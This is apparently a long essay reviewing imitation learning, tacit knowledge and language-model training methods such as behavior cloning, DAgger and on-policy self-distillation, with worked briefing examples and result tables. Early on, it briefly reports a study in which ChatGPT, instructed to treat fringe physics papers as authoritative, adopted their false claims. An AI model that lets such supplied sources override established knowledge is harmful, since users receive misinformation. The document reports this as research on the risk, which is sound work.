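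Several of these reasons leave traces in text that a program can look up, such as the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but they object that a statistical measure of relevance would also rule out radical new ideas. They did not test a language model on the paper.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers about the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists scored its answers at or near zero. Without the papers and the instruction, the same underlying model rejected the fringe claims and scored between 6 and 10 out of 10. The study is a warning about manipulation, but the comparison also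 suggests that the model's ordinary training had taught it which position specialists held.

Models did worse when Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up an impossible discovery. The prompt described a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun spiraling into a black hole a hundred times heavier than the star, detected by the American observatory LIGO. Only one or two models flagged that neutron stars cannot be more than about 2.5 times as massive as the sun, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a system. The task was to write an article, not to check the claim, so some models may have been going along with the premise. But a good assistant would have pointed out the problems before writing the article.

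### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers a switch to box B. Box A had a 1/3 chance of holding the car at the start, and opening C does not change that, so B now has a 2/3 chance and the contestant should switch.

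In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. The contestant could see where the car was, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. About a year later, language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had added the answer by hand, not because the models reasoned better. To test this, they needed a variation that nobody had written about.

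In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models and model versions, including ChatGPT 4o and o3, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, what a contestant should do when the few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and kept ten. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, which provides milk and meat, than a car.

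By the same arithmetic, a contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A instead of switching, because A holds a goat with probability 2/3 and box B with probability 1/3. One person wanted to switch to box C, where the goat was already visible, which is even better if the rules allow it. The experiment is close to the test of responsiveness, because the question stayed the same while the evidence about what the contestant wanted changed. The models gave the same advice as before.

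The comparison was not quite even, because the people had just heard the standard solution, which may have prompted them to look for what was different this time. Collins and Thorne do not describe preparing the models in the same way. They also discarded two replies that gave an answer without a reason and two that disputed the original solution, so we don't know whether those four people had thought about the goats. It is also reasonable to treat the setting of a logic puzzle as irrelevant, and a survivor might still want the car. The best answer covers both possibilities, as several people's answers did.

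It is also unclear whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. Post-apocalyptic stories are full of people who need food more than cars, so the training text probably contained enough to work out what a goat would be worth. Collins and Thorne could have checked by asking the models separately which prize a survivor would prefer, but they do not report doing so. They discuss a related failure called overshadowing, in which a model gives a familiar answer and overlooks the details of a new question. Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat was to be alive a day after being put into a box with a radioactive isotope. The model answered 50 percent, as in Schrödinger's paradox, where the cat starts out alive. Collins and Thorne concede that the goat result could also be described as overshadowing.

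Their explanation is also hard to prove wrong. They expect models to get the apocalypse question right within a year or two, because people will have written about it by then. If a model succeeds, they can credit the new text, and if it fails, they can say people have not written enough about it yet. One of their observations fits the theory poorly. Collins tried a version in which the doors were solid but the goats had left droppings on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They say that how it did this "remains a puzzle." A better test would keep many new variations off the internet and try them on each new generation of models.

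### What would a learner have to share with the community?

The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that communities have collective knowledge at all. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that they end up with some identical thing in common. Turner traces the mistake to philosophers who confused a claim about what people logically must share with a factual claim about groups. In *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), he also rejects the idea that we store tacit knowledge as something like sentences and retrieve it when asked. He argues instead that when we put it into words, we make up a statement for a particular audience, relying on our ability to understand other people.

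On Turner's view, two aides could both write letters that are frank enough without sharing a rule. One might imagine how the recipient will react, while the other remembers letters that went badly. Similarly, a language model would need habits of its own that fit well enough with other people's, but it wouldn't have to absorb something that only members of the community possess. This removes one reason for thinking that machines cannot learn what Collins calls collective knowledge. Interaction still matters, because people adjust their habits by responding to one another. Turner's view also gives us less reason to infer the same judgment from the same behavior, as with Mara and Tobias.

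Céline Budding looks inside the model instead. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom tacit knowledge of a rule is an internal structure that makes a system follow the rule, although nobody wrote the rule into it. Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: inputs with a common meaning lead to their outputs through a common internal cause, not through a separate memorized path for each.
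- Syntactic structure: those inputs share a property that brings the common cause into play.

Davies thought neural networks of this kind failed the third condition because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding weakens the condition to require only similar representations, and argues that current language models meet it.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited the network so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. These edits usually carried over to rewordings of the same question and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if one internal cause produced all the model's answers about the tower. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits changed other facts too or failed to carry over to rewordings, and other researchers found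 that edits in different places worked about as well, so the method may not find where a model stores a fact.

Budding and Collins mean different things by tacit knowledge. The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit in GPT-J only because nobody can easily read it off the network, though it can be found in any guidebook. So Budding's argument does not show that a model has collective tacit knowledge. But the difference between a common cause and a memorized list is useful for studying imitation. If researchers could find the part of a model that registers what a briefing is for, they could change that part and see whether the choice between a note and a file changed too. The choice would change in a model like Mara, but in a model like Tobias they would have to change the part that registers flights.

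### Proofs without an apprenticeship

Collins and Thorne conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans, not the LLMs." They argue that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing more down, and that models fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. Mathematics has since provided strong evidence against the second claim. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The model could not have copied that construction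 from earlier writing.

Collins and Thorne allow that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where specialists agree so fully on their methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They say this work needs no creativity and is limited only by time and resources. That poorly describes inventing a new construction in mathematics, even though a program can check a formal proof. They could revise the theory to say that machines can be original wherever there is a fixed test of success. That would concede much more than their present view that language models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought.

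Collins and Thorne's claim that the intelligence is only in the humans has another difficulty. In Collins's theory, human knowledge is collective too, and brains mostly extract knowledge from the groups around them. A physicist depends on other people's work, and we still call her intelligent. Collins and Thorne explicitly set aside the possibility that human understanding grows in the same way as a model's. Unless they can rule it out, a model's dependence on human writing does not show that their claim is right.

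The proof does not show that a model has learned collective tacit knowledge, or that imitation alone could have produced the proof. People had posed the conjecture and decided it was worth proving. A system can also use a proof checker to find out whether an attempt works, without being brought into the mathematical community. No such program can check whether a letter between two ministers is frank enough. The aide learns that from how people react to the letters, and a record of the letters alone doesn't include those reactions.

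## Why can a faithful copy lose the helper's reasons?

A record of letters can leave out what the writer knew before starting, as well as how people reacted to them. Suppose the minister's chief of staff phones the aide every morning to explain what the day's briefing is for, and nobody records the calls. What the aide learns is privileged information, which the demonstrator uses but the learner will not have when it acts. It isn't tacit, since the aide could repeat it word for word. Mara and Tobias saw the same calendar and relied on different parts of it, whereas a program that copies this aide never sees the reason for each choice. Copying more accurately does not help, because the reason is missing from everything the program sees.

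### An average over goals

Let *h* stand for the visible history, meaning everything the learner can see when it has to act, such as the request and earlier messages. The informed aide knows both *h* and the hidden goal θ, and acts according to a policy πₑ(*a* | *h*, θ). The clone sees only *h*. The behavior-cloning penalty is smallest when the clone's probabilities match how often each action followed *h* in the record. Those frequencies mix the days when the minister wanted a note with the days when she wanted a file. The perfect clone is therefore

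π(*a* | *h*) = Σ p(θ | *h*) πₑ(*a* | *h*, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible goals and p(θ | *h*) is how likely each goal is, given the history.

Suppose that when the minister requests "something on the port dispute," she wants a short note 60 percent of the time and a full file 40 percent of the time. Sending the right document is worth +1 and sending the wrong one −1. Asking her first and then sending the right document is worth +0.8, because the question takes a little of her time. The informed aide always sends the right document. The clone sends notes and files in the same proportions, but regardless of what she wants that day. It is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and wrong with probability 0.48, so it averages +0.04 per request.

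| Helper | What the helper does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed aide | Sends the right document | 1 |
| Perfect clone of the informed aide | Sends a note 60% of the time, a file 40% | 0.04 |
| The same clone, set to take its most probable action | Always sends a note | 0.2 |
| Aide who sees only the request | Asks, then sends the right document | 0.8 |
| Perfect clone of that aide | Asks, then sends the right document | 0.8 |

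The clone of the informed aide never asks what the minister wants, because the aide already knew. The clone learns the aide's average behavior across goals, and since the aide never asked under any goal, asking has probability zero in the average too. A planning assistant would compare the value of guessing with the value of asking, but the cloning penalty depends on neither. The second aide knew less and scored lower than the first, but is much better to copy. This aide's choice to ask depended only on the request, and the minister's answer then became part of the visible history, so the clone could see all the information behind the aide's choices.

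The imitation gap is the performance lost because a demonstrator acted on privileged information. Here it is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Of this, 0.2 is lost because the clone didn't hear the phone call, and even the best helper with the clone's view would lose that much. The other 0.76 is lost because the clone copies someone who never had to act without that information. Developers could create the same gap without noticing. If a worker invents a request and then writes the ideal reply, the worker already knows what the request is for and has no reason to ask.

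The formula also shows that a clone of an informed helper can respond to evidence about the goal when that evidence is visible. Suppose the minister wants a file on 95 percent of the days when the port's lawyer is on the invitation. On those days the perfect clone sends a file 95 percent of the time and earns 0.81, slightly more than it would by asking. The clone learns what the lawyer's name suggests even if the aide heard the answer by phone and never looked at the invitation. It fails when the visible evidence is not enough and a good helper would look for more.

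### Mistaking an act for evidence

A second problem arises when the clone goes beyond sending one document, because its own earlier acts become part of the history. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on recordings of the expert. The model doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in the recordings, the model then predicts with certainty that its own box does too, although the correct probability is one half.

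Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. When an informed expert acts, the act is evidence about what the expert knew, but when the model acts, its act reveals nothing new about the world. They write the model's own act as do(*a*), a notation from causal inference for an action that someone imposes from outside. After an act *a* and an observation *o*, the two ways of updating are

p(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ p(θ) p(*a* | θ) p(*o* | θ, *a*)

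p(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ p(θ) p(*o* | θ, *a*).

The only difference is the factor p(*a* | θ), which treats the act as evidence about θ. It should be included when the expert acted and dropped when the model did.

Suppose the port talks last a week, with an updated briefing every morning for the same purpose. The informed aide sends the wrong kind of document on 5 percent of mornings. The minister complains about the length 70 percent of the time when she gets a file but needed a note, and 20 percent of the time when she needed the file. The clone happens to send a file on Monday. The table compares the probability that she wants a file under the two ways of updating.

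| Events so far | Own acts counted as evidence | Own acts not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent yet | 40% | 40% |
| Clone sends a file | 93% | 40% |
| Minister complains | 78% | 16% |
| Clone sends another file, minister complains again | 95% | 5% |

The clone becomes more confident in the file as the complaints pile up, but it is still copying the aide faithfully. In the record, 78 percent of first-morning complaints about a file came on days when she needed it, and the aide, who knew she needed it, rightly carried on. The clone has copied the aide's habit of carrying on despite complaints without the knowledge that justified it.

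A more careless aide would have been safer to copy. If the aide had sent the wrong document on 30 percent of mornings, the same first complaint would have lowered the clone's estimate to 31 percent, and further complaints would have lowered it more. The clone recovers if the evidence in the minister's replies is stronger than the evidence it wrongly takes from its own acts.

The clone could learn from the complaints if it treated its own acts as interventions. In effect, it would draw a goal at random according to the corrected probabilities, act as the aide would for that goal, and update on the reply. Ortega and colleagues note that this approach converges to the expert's behavior under broad conditions, and that delusion matters less when the observations already identify the task, as a detailed request might. But even the corrected clone would not ask on Monday morning, because it still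 chooses among things the informed aide would have done.

### When can a copy catch up?

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which a learner can make up, during an episode, for lacking information the expert had. The hidden context must be identifiable, meaning that a long enough history reveals it, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The week of port talks meets both conditions, since complaints gradually reveal what the minister wants and a bad briefing on Monday does not ruin Friday's. A single briefing before a state funeral meets neither, because the helper has no earlier complaints to learn from and no later briefing in which to recover.

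Even under these conditions, the training method matters. Swamy and colleagues compared learners that train only on the expert's recordings with on-policy learners, which also train on situations their own actions produce. They proved that an on-policy learner whose errors eventually vanish will match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode. For a learner that uses only recordings, their bound adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and they showed that on some problems the learner does no better than this bound. Early mistakes can also compound by leading a learner into situations the expert never met.

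Their simplest test had five levers, one of which was correct for the whole episode. The expert knew which one and pulled it 80 percent of the time. The learner wasn't told, but after each pull it received feedback that was right 70 percent of the time. The learner trained on recordings picked a lever at random and kept pulling it. After 2,000 pulls it was still right only about one time in five, while the on-policy learner matched the expert. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition latching, and note that other researchers had seen it in self-driving systems that repeat their last steering or braking action. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could make the learner trained on recordings fail instead of succeed. As with the careless aide, it worked with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes.

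In another test, a simulated running robot had to reach a target speed that only the expert could see. The learner saw only whether it was going too fast or too slow. The behavior-cloning learner performed worse when it was given its last five steps of history, even though that history should have helped it work out the target. The guarantee for on-policy learners applies only to a long-run average, in which the effect of early mistakes shrinks toward zero. This limits its relevance to helping, because a minister who gets the wrong papers on Monday and Tuesday is unlikely to judge her aide by a long-run average.

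Other researchers have asked when recordings alone can guarantee that a copy will match the expert. The difficulty is confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both the demonstrator's action and its result. The informed aide's notes nearly always pleased the minister because the aide sent them only when she wanted one. Someone who sent a note every day would please her 60 percent of the time. The record therefore makes notes look far more reliable than they would be if the clone sent them.

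Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim studied this problem in 2020. Swamy and colleagues summarize the problem this way: a learner may be unable to interpret the expert's actions if those actions depend on something the learner cannot see and that leaves no trace elsewhere in the situation. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work with a condition called causal consistency, which requires that an action have the same distribution of results in a given visible situation whether the expert chose it or someone imposed it. One way to check this is the backdoor condition, which holds when the visible information blocks every route by which a hidden cause could link the action to its result. Many hidden reasons are harmless by this standard. For example, if an aide uses blue folders because the green ones are upstairs, the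 briefing is just as good even though the learner will never know why.

When hidden causes may affect both the reward and the next situation, Ruan and colleagues prove that no policy learned from the recordings is guaranteed to match the expert. For any record in which every action sometimes occurs, they can construct a world that would have produced the same record but in which every possible copy does worse than the expert. The briefing example shows why. The aide sent notes on 60 percent of days, and they all worked, but nobody tried a note on the other days. So a policy of always sending notes would please the minister between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and we can't narrow this down from the record. She might be hard to please, as in our example, or she might have been happy with a note every day.

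The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't mean that every copy will fail. Ruan and colleagues also give two algorithms for milder cases, in which hidden causes affect only the reward or only the next situation. But a developer has to know which case applies and can't tell from the recordings alone.

### Teachers who have seen the solution

In 2026 many researchers ran into the imitation gap while using on-policy self-distillation to train language models to solve problems. In this method, the same model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also has extra information in its prompt, usually a worked solution. At each token of the student's attempt, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026),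 a review of this work, describes such a teacher as better informed than the student but no stronger.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved the averaging formula for this setting, using a slightly simplified training objective. The expected penalty has two parts. One measures how far the student is from the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have been shown, and training can reduce this to zero. The other, which does not depend on the student, equals the conditional mutual information I(*A*; *R* | *Z*). This measures how much better someone could predict the teacher's next token *A* by seeing the privileged text *R* as well as the student's view *Z*. For the informed aide who never slips, it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two documents. The best student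 is also at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. In this example, the clone chooses between the note and the file with nearly equal probability, even though the informed aide is always certain which to use.

Hossain and colleagues tested where the teacher's advantage lay by cutting students' attempts off partway and letting the model continue with the solution, as the teacher, or without it, as the student. With their smallest model, on attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. An unrelated solution did not help. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. But about 70 percent of ordinary training took place on attempts that never reached a verified answer, where the teacher relied most on the solution the student could not see.

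The researchers then trained the models only along attempts that had reached the right answer. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points over the original models at three sizes, while the standard method's gain fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. The study covers only contest mathematics and one family of models, mostly with single training runs, and the two methods' results at the smallest size were too close to show which was better. Still, the result fits the briefing example, in which the aide with no secret to rely on was the better one to copy.

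In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what students learn from teachers that have extra help in their prompts. Given eight tries at each of 725 problems, their model solved 76 percent with the question alone, and between 96 and 99 percent when its prompt included a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems. Students trained by the teachers with this help scored 56, 56 and 63 percent on a separate mathematics contest, compared with 66 percent without such training. The contest has only 30 problems, so the smallest drop is about one problem. Some students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they hadn't been given one. They had copied a reference to something in another model's prompt, as had the models that mentioned an "oververbosity" level absent from their instructions.

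Some of the leakage was visible in the teachers' suggestions. In a separate check, Du and colleagues gave the teacher an outline of the solution and let it continue for up to 16 tokens from points where it strongly disagreed with the student. These continuations contained 64 recognizable corrections and 507 explicit references to the private outline.

A copy can also fail to learn when to reconsider, a subtler loss that resembles the clone's failure to ask. Robert and Qader report that a teacher model that has seen the answer assigns lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe," which models write when they are about to reconsider. The teacher has nothing to reconsider, so its student learns to skip a step it needs when working alone. In one study they review, this kind of training lowered the scores of models built for long reasoning by up to 17 percent, although the same privileged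 information helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

### Which kinds of privileged information transfer?

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, found that self-distillation worked when the privileged text was a rule shared by all the examples, such as a system prompt or a general preference about how to respond. It failed in their mathematics tests, where each text was specific to one problem. They attribute the failure to the student learning a single policy that averages what the teacher would do under many different solutions. A shared rule avoids this problem because the teacher sees the same text every time. Similarly, a newcomer could learn from the aide's briefings that the minister always wants figures in a table, even if the aide learned it in a private conversation.

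Information about a single case can also transfer if the learner can recover it from what it sees. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained small models to advise other models that they could not change. The example advice came from a teacher that had seen the correct answers and the other model's failures. In an online shopping task, useful advice included the size and color to click, which were already in the customer's request. The share of fully successful purchases rose from 3.8 to 23.2 percent. In a database task, the most useful advice would have included the right tables and columns, but the adviser saw only the question and a hint, not the database's layout. Accuracy rose from 40.0 to 43.1 percent, about a quarter of the gain available from choosing the best strategy for each question. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only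 suggestive.

In *VC-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by changing only what the teacher saw. The problems combined a question with an image. One kind of privileged information was a visual cue, which pointed out the relevant details of the image without giving the answer. The table shows the results for their largest model. The teacher's score is on the training problems, and the student's is an average over six sets of science and mathematics tests.

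| What the teacher saw | Teacher's score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.9 | 61.0 |
| A full line of reasoning | 96.6 | 60.3 |
| A general description of the image | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| A visual cue | 82.3 | 63.4 |

The student scored 58.0 before training, so all four kinds helped, unlike in the experiment by Du and colleagues. The teacher solved problems best when it had the answer, but the student learned most when the teacher had the cue. A student can learn to find the relevant part of an image by itself because it has the image. The cue also produced the best average at the two smaller sizes, but its lead over the answer there was only about one point. Wang and colleagues kept only cues that reliably led the teacher to the right answer, which may explain some of the cue's advantage.

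Robert and Qader draw a similar rule from robotics, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. They cite a program that learned to drive from camera images by copying another program that was given the exact position of everything on the road. The copying worked because the images contained most of that information. They also rank privileged information from riskiest to safest, with the final answer at the risky end and feedback on errors near the safe end, but warn that the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

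### Missing information and missing judgment

The clone could not work out what the chief of staff said on the phone, however skilled it was, but a student that cannot solve a contest problem lacks judgment or skill, which more training can supply. Hossain and colleagues point out that the problem determines its reference solution, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle work out what the teacher was shown. In their experiments, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 17 in a larger model, as we would expect if a better reasoner could work out much of the privileged information.

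We can tell whether a learner lacks judgment or information by imagining the best possible helper seeing exactly what the learner sees. If that helper would know what to do, the learner lacks judgment, and enough varied examples could help. A newcomer who sees the lawyer's name on the invitation and still sends a one-page note has this problem. If even the best helper would be unsure, the learner lacks information. More recordings of an informed aide will only make its estimate of 60 to 40 more exact, so someone has to give it access to the call, or it has to ask.

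Knowing when to ask takes judgment, which is often tacit. An aide has to sense when he is too unsure to go ahead without asking, and whether the minister will mind the question that morning. The informed aide may have excellent judgment about this, but because of the phone call, nobody ever sees it used. Developers can avoid the problem by showing demonstrators only what the assistant will see. The demonstrators will then do worse on some tasks than they would with full information, but their examples will include the questions they had to ask.

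## What happens when a copy must act, err and learn on its own?

Even when the demonstrator and learner see the same things, a copy can go wrong once it starts work, because its actions affect what it sees next. If it gives the port's owners a wrong figure on Monday, their messages on Tuesday will be about that figure. The experienced aide never made this mistake, so no recording shows how to correct it.

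### Why small errors can grow

Suppose a task has *T* steps, and at each step the copy departs from what the demonstrator would do with probability ε. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two limits on how much worse the copy can do than the demonstrator.

The first limit, ε*T*², applies when we measure ε in the demonstrator's situations, as behavior cloning does. The copy makes about ε*T* errors, and each may spoil up to *T* steps by leading to situations the copy has never seen. The second limit, *u*ε*T*, applies when we measure ε in the situations the copy gets into. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If the demonstrator can correct the mistake at once, *u* is about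 1 and the limit is ε*T*. With ε = 0.01, *T* = 100 and *u* = 1, the first limit is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so every step might go wrong, while the second is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The first limit describes the worst case, but a simple example comes fairly close to it. Suppose a copy has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step, and after its first slip every later step also goes badly. Step *t* then goes badly with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 bad steps out of 100 on average. The table compares this copy with one that slips just as often but recovers at once.

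| Steps in the task | Bad steps if the copy recovers at once (ε*T*) | Bad steps if it never recovers | Worst-case limit (ε*T*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the damage for the copy that recovers and nearly quadruples it for the copy that doesn't. Both copies match 99 percent of the demonstrator's recorded choices, so a test on those recordings would give them the same score.

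### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

More recordings may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game by copying a person. Extra laps by the person did not reduce the number of times the program fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples in four steps:

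1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner does the task, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The demonstrator says what he or she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier examples, trains the learner again, and returns to step 2.

After 15 rounds, with about one lap of training in each, the kart never fell off the track. The researchers also trained a copy of a near-perfect Super Mario Bros. player. The plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger fixed this by collecting the expert's choices in those positions.

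The gain was smaller in a third test, where a program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. Plain copying got 83.6 percent of letters right and DAgger got 85.5 percent. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses, so mistakes had little chance to spread.

DAgger helps little with mistakes that nobody can repair, because *u* may then be as large as *T*, in which case the second limit is no better than the first. For example, if the copy sends the port's owners the minister's final offer, knowing what the aide would do next is of little use.

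### When plain copying is good enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened the case for methods like DAgger, which many researchers had preferred because of the ε*T*² limit. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step, while the paper considers how likely the copy is to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a task. For copies that use one policy at every step and train with the logarithmic penalty that SFT also uses, this probability falls as the number of recorded tasks grows and does not rise with the length of the task. A copy with a 1 percent chance of departing anywhere in 100 steps loses at most one step on average, even if it never recovers.

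They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, corrections from the demonstrator cannot improve on this guarantee. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to copy. The results for text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the quadratic penalty can return, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. Real helpers' choices do vary, and a model may be unable to represent everything an experienced aide does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator's, errors can again grow with the length of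 the text. In principle a learner could avoid this growth, but efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a limit.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) offers a way around part of this difficulty. An aide's habits may be too complicated to copy even when the minister's standard for an acceptable briefing is fairly simple, and many different briefings may meet that standard. The paper assumes only that the standard is simple. Under that assumption, training a model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible can fail, but a different algorithm learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator. The theory covers single answers, not long tasks.

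Physical help is harder to copy than written help. Words are discrete, so a copy can choose exactly the same word as the demonstrator, but it can only approximate the force of a lift. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a copy with a simple, smooth policy takes continuous actions, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and choosing several movements at a time reduced it in their simulations. These results suggest that a robot helping a frail man out of his chair needs more varied demonstrations, or a more complex policy, than an assistant that writes.

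### The brake light

Tobias, who chose briefings by looking for flights, shows that an imitator can also fail when no information is hidden from it. An imitator is especially likely to pick up such misleading cues from traces of the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later. A program that copies the driver may therefore learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A program that cannot see the dashboard drives better because it has to watch the road.

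One study tested how extra information affects imitation, using a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot, and three Atari games. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the number was better at predicting recorded moves it had not trained on, but worse at playing.

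De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results on simulated driving. A copy that could see the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that could not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Researchers who compared the copies only on prediction would have chosen the one that crashed more.

To fix this, they trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then worked out which subset the demonstrator relied on. They either tried out the resulting policies and compared scores, or asked the expert about situations in which the policies disagreed most. The second method, which amounts to looking for a day like the state funeral abroad, took far fewer questions than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) used recordings alone to address the case where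 the misleading cue is the previous action.

These small networks were trained from scratch. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cars and brakes, so it may be less likely to make this mistake, but it can still learn to rely on the wrong cue. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models fine-tuned on instructions in one fixed wording kept acting on what those instructions had meant in training, even when new instructions meant something else. Varying the prompts during training largely fixed this.

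### Copying and practice in language models

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that included finding a route through city streets. Models trained with RL coped when the rules or the scenery changed, while models trained with SFT mostly did not. The models still needed some SFT before RL, because otherwise their output was too irregular for RL to improve. In response to the popular claim that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes, Lin and colleagues trained models with SFT on varied prompts and examples that included the reasoning. SFT then matched or beat RL on their tests, including on harder problems than those in training.

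The original comparison may also have given SFT too little to learn from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but RL had used eight attempts at each problem. When SFT received as many attempts, about 138,000 in all, it generalized about as well as RL. About 98,000 of those attempts had reached the wrong answer, and including them helped, possibly because many of their steps were sound. The larger collections also contained more rare solution methods, a kind of variety that the residents' videos of perfect operations lacked.

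SFT did best, and beat RL, when 90 percent of the examples came from the same model after RL and 10 percent came from a stronger model. Copying succeeded here, but most of the examples came from the model's own practice during RL, so developers who want such demonstrations have to run RL first.

Long tasks give a more direct test of compounding error. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to repair real software over many turns of searching, editing and testing. At each turn, either the small model or a stronger teacher model acted, and the teacher always supplied the action it would have taken. The teacher acted often at first and less as training went on. The table shows the percentage of 466 repair tasks that the models solved after training.

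| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RL | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation (only the student acts) | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

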